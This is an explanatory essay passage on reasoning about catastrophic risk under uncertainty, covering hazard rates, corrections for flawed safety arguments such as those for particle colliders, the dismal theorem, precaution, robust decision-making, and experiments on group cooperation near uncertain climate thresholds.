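The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe occurs in a given year if it has not occurred already. Imagine two worlds. In one, the hazard rate is always 0.1 per cent, as it might be if the only threat were a rare shock from outside. In the other, it starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year because resilience is wearing away. If we begin by thinking the two equally likely and then see no catastrophe, our confidence that the rate is constant grows slowly:

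| Period | Risk over the period, constant rate | Risk over the period, rising rate | Probability that the rate is constant, if the period was calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 2% | 50.2% |
| 50 years | 5% | 26% | 56% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 67% | 73% |

After ten calm years, we have learned almost nothing about whether the risk of catastrophe is rising. After a hundred, we should still put the probability that it is rising at more than one in four, and if it is, the risk has reached about 2 per cent a year. We could probably find out much sooner by measuring whatever would make the risk rise, such as growing debts or shrinking reserves.

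A calm record is even less help with extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a case in which experts overlooked this. Physicists had argued that particle colliders are safe partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people will always find their own planet intact, however often such collisions destroy planets. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had been running for five years on the basis of a safety report that missed this problem.

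### When the argument itself may be wrong

A report that puts a risk at one in a million really gives the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues correct for the chance that it isn't. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that the argument gives one in a million, that it has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were flawed. The total is

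0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = about 11 in a million,

and ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw isn't too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and journals don't retract every flawed paper. Some mistakes are slips in calculation. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. Other mistakes lie in the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they ignored what one form of lithium would contribute. Sometimes a whole theory is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats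 it from within.

The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain a flaw. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of the Brookhaven collider destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

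The correction itself depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. With the other numbers unchanged, it gives these totals:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Ord and colleagues accept that the probability of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, and that we have very little idea of its value for colliders. A sensible starting point is whatever we would have believed if nobody had made the argument. A bridge is probably safe even if the engineer's proof of its safety contains a slip, because most bridges are safe. But we know that from thousands of other bridges, and we have no comparable record of other civilisations. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence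 than for producing a better estimate.

Extra uncertainty can lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but it can hardly lower an estimate of one in a billion, which is already close to zero. By the same reasoning, it lowers very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance that an ocean current will collapse this century. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and we would put the risk at 5 per cent if it were, the overall risk is about 65 per cent.

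A second argument helps if it could be right even when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, would both fail only once in 10,000 cases, which would reduce the total risk in the original example from 11 in a million to about 1.1. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. The first argument was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that even stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

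### Acting on a range

When experts disagree, it is more honest to give a range than a single probability, and sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. Suppose a food reserve costs £2 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if supplies failed. It is worth buying if the risk of failure is above 2 per cent, so the decision is to buy if the range is 3 to 10 per cent and not to buy if it is 0.5 to 1 per cent. A range of 0.1 to 10 per cent includes risks on both sides of 2 per cent, so people need another rule. They could take the average, or act as if the worst figure were true, but a very cautious expert could then determine the decision by adding one alarming number. The ends of a range can also be as arbitrary as a single estimate.

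In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the worst outcomes could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An extra pound is worth more to poorer people. If we have little data about how bad a catastrophe might be, the distribution of possible losses has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses remain fairly likely. Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the expected value of an extra pound in that uncertain future is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything it has today to guarantee a little wealth later.

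Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a collapse. If it happens, there is one chance in two that incomes halve, one in four that they fall to a quarter, one in eight that they fall to an eighth, and so on. Suppose too that an extra pound is worth four times as much each time incomes halve. Each further halving is half as likely but makes the pound four times as valuable, so it adds twice as much to the pound's expected value as the one before. The total therefore has no limit. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite.

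William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It assumes that an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as incomes approach zero. If so, people would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin, but they don't. He also argued that ruinous climate change would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions as evidence of the danger emerged.

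Nordhaus is right that nobody should take the infinity literally, but limiting losses doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a guaranteed future pound is worth about £21 if we count only the first ten halvings, and about £21,000 if we count twenty. Hardly anyone could say which cut-off is correct, so analysts can justify almost any level of spending. His point about reacting to bad news also depends on how quickly the catastrophe unfolds, since a sudden collapse may leave governments no time to react.

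### Precaution and robust plans

Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle in 2014 that avoids estimating catastrophic losses. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but they would forbid any action that could cause irreversible harm everywhere until its supporters had shown with near certainty that it was safe. They reason that anyone who keeps taking the same small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.

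That reason is weaker if people can reduce the risk over time. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total stays below 2 per cent forever. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly to strong versions of precaution. He argues that refusing to act has risks too, so a strict principle would forbid every option. Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops. Critics replied that researchers can test such crops one at a time, and that a ban could leave farmers without a defence against a new plant disease.

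Another worry is that anyone could block anything by claiming it might destroy the world. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way this could cause a disaster, so a disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking warnings of enormous harm seriously even at low probabilities, adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

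This kind of precaution suits a catastrophe that might follow from one identifiable step, such as releasing a dangerous technology. It would do much less to prevent an accumulative catastrophe, because each of the smaller harms may be local and reversible. A government could allow each one under the rule that Taleb and colleagues accept for local harm, and still end up with a fragile society.

Robust decision-making starts from plans instead of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it in the early 2000s. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and change the plan or add a fallback. They used it to examine a water agency's plans in southern California, and found that the plans would do worst if rainfall, water imports and the amount of water soaking into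 the ground all fell. The agency could then watch for those conditions without having to agree on how likely they were.

A city choosing between three plans might compare them like this, with costs in millions of pounds:

| Plan | Cost if decline is gradual | Cost if failure is sudden | Most the city could regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and repair | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Build up reserves | 60 | 40 | 40 |
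| Some of both | 35 | 60 | 20 |

A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the same future. The mixed plan is never the cheapest for a given future, but its regret is always small. It also has the lowest average cost whenever the probability of sudden failure is between about 27 and 56 per cent, so the city needs only a rough estimate of that probability.

This method's weakness is that someone has to choose the futures. Adding one in which a fire destroys the reserves could change the ranking, even if such a fire is very unlikely. Analysts therefore still need some sense of probability to decide which futures to put in the table, and no simulation can include a danger nobody has thought of.

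### Why groups miss an uncertain threshold

A group might agree that caution is sensible and still fail to act on it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each student €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each student lost €15. The students announced nonbinding proposals and pledges beforehand.

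When the players knew their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups avoided it. All ten did so when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the players proposed more than before, about 166 chips on average, but contributed only 77. Nine of these ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 93 per cent chance of it.

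The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have given 135, the last player's 15 chips decide whether that player loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, plus the €0.05 each earns from every chip, so a selfish player has no reason to pay €1 for it, although it is worth €2 to the group. The group would have done best to contribute 200 chips and remove the risk entirely, 50 more than with the known threshold, but uncertainty weakened each player's incentive to contribute.

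The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty a group can bear. A chip is worth €1 to the player who buys it only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than

€15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students:

| Possible threshold | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
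|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

Scientists might hope to restore cooperation by narrowing the range as a threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried this with 240 people in groups of six, who played for ten rounds. Players who fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that it was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of them received a surprise warning halfway through:

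| Information in the second half | Average total contributed | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240, no warning | $101 | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. Even then, just two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe, and with so few groups the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be chance. Hurlstone, White and Newell set a more demanding threshold in a later experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. The threshold was reached by 64 per cent of groups when players knew it exactly and 28 per cent when they did not. Precise warnings that the threshold was closer than players had thought increased contributions, but only 36 per cent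 of the groups that received them reached it. At an easier threshold with a narrower range, uncertainty did not reduce contributions.

Real warnings are much less precise than the ones that worked. Scientists still can't estimate the Greenland ice sheet's temperature threshold to within two degrees, and statistical warning signals often give false alarms.

These are games for small sums between equals, so the numbers don't apply directly to governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's own formula implies that players could cooperate even under the widest range of thresholds if each stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Countries that expected an existential catastrophe and trusted one another might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that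 stayed outside it, so joining was in a government's interest whatever it thought about the threshold.

### Preparing for both paths

The best preparation for a gradual decline is to notice it and reverse it. Somebody has to measure the soil, the debt or the fish stock, compare the readings with older ones, and have the power to reduce the pressure. Often nobody has that power. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* calls early warning "inert without an action space", and points out that no one has a standing mandate or funds for early action on Arctic tipping points. Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues for precautionary governance that adapts as conditions change, because governments can no longer plan for a stable climate. Early action is more urgent if the decline involves hysteresis.

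Coping with a sudden failure requires food stores, generators and spare parts that are already in place, and people who have practised using them. Separating systems also helps, although small losses can't then be spread across them.

Some measures help against both sudden and gradual catastrophe. A six-month food reserve would feed a country through six months without any harvest or imports, or cover a 10 per cent shortfall for five years, giving it time to find other crops. Paying down debt, keeping spare capacity and training people to run essential equipment by hand also help in both cases. Such measures are a good place to start when experts can't agree on which kind of catastrophe to expect.

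Cooke summarises a theory of accidents in which the sociologist Charles Perrow warns against just adding safeguards. Operators on the spot need the freedom to deal with small faults before they spread if a system has many interacting parts, while somebody at the centre needs to react at once if faults spread quickly. A system with both features needs both local and central control, and Perrow thought people should abandon the most dangerous of these systems. Other scholars consider this too fatalistic, but safety devices can create new ways for a system to fail and can tempt managers to run it faster. Buffers that slow a failure and controls that operators can understand avoid some of these problems.

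### Two objections to caution

Resilience costs money that could do good elsewhere. A government that stockpiles grain for a famine that never comes has less to spend on hospitals. Because the cost is visible every year and the benefit may never appear, governments and firms are constantly tempted to cut back. The expense is a good reason to start with cheap measures and those that also help in smaller emergencies, but it is a weak reason to keep no reserves, because a firm or country that saves money this way may be passing the risk on to others.

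Resilience can also keep a bad system going. A dictatorship with large reserves can survive protests that would have brought down a poorer one, and a bank that expects a rescue can take reckless risks. It therefore matters what a government makes resilient. Stores of food and clean water protect people under any regime, while guarantees for a particular bank or ministry mainly protect the institution. The two can overlap, because people may depend on a bad institution for their food.

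A different objection is that humility about forecasts becomes an excuse for ignoring them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials, only their judgement and some worrying evidence from earlier flights. People often have to choose using only rough and disputed probabilities, and doing nothing is one of the choices.

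A decision about whether to fund protection implies a probability of catastrophe, even if nobody states one. A government that declines to spend £2 million on a reserve that would prevent £100 million of damage is acting as if the risk were below 2 per cent. Someone who wants to spend £50 million on the same protection is acting as if the risk were at least 50 per cent. The government may be right, but both should be willing to explain their judgement to the public.
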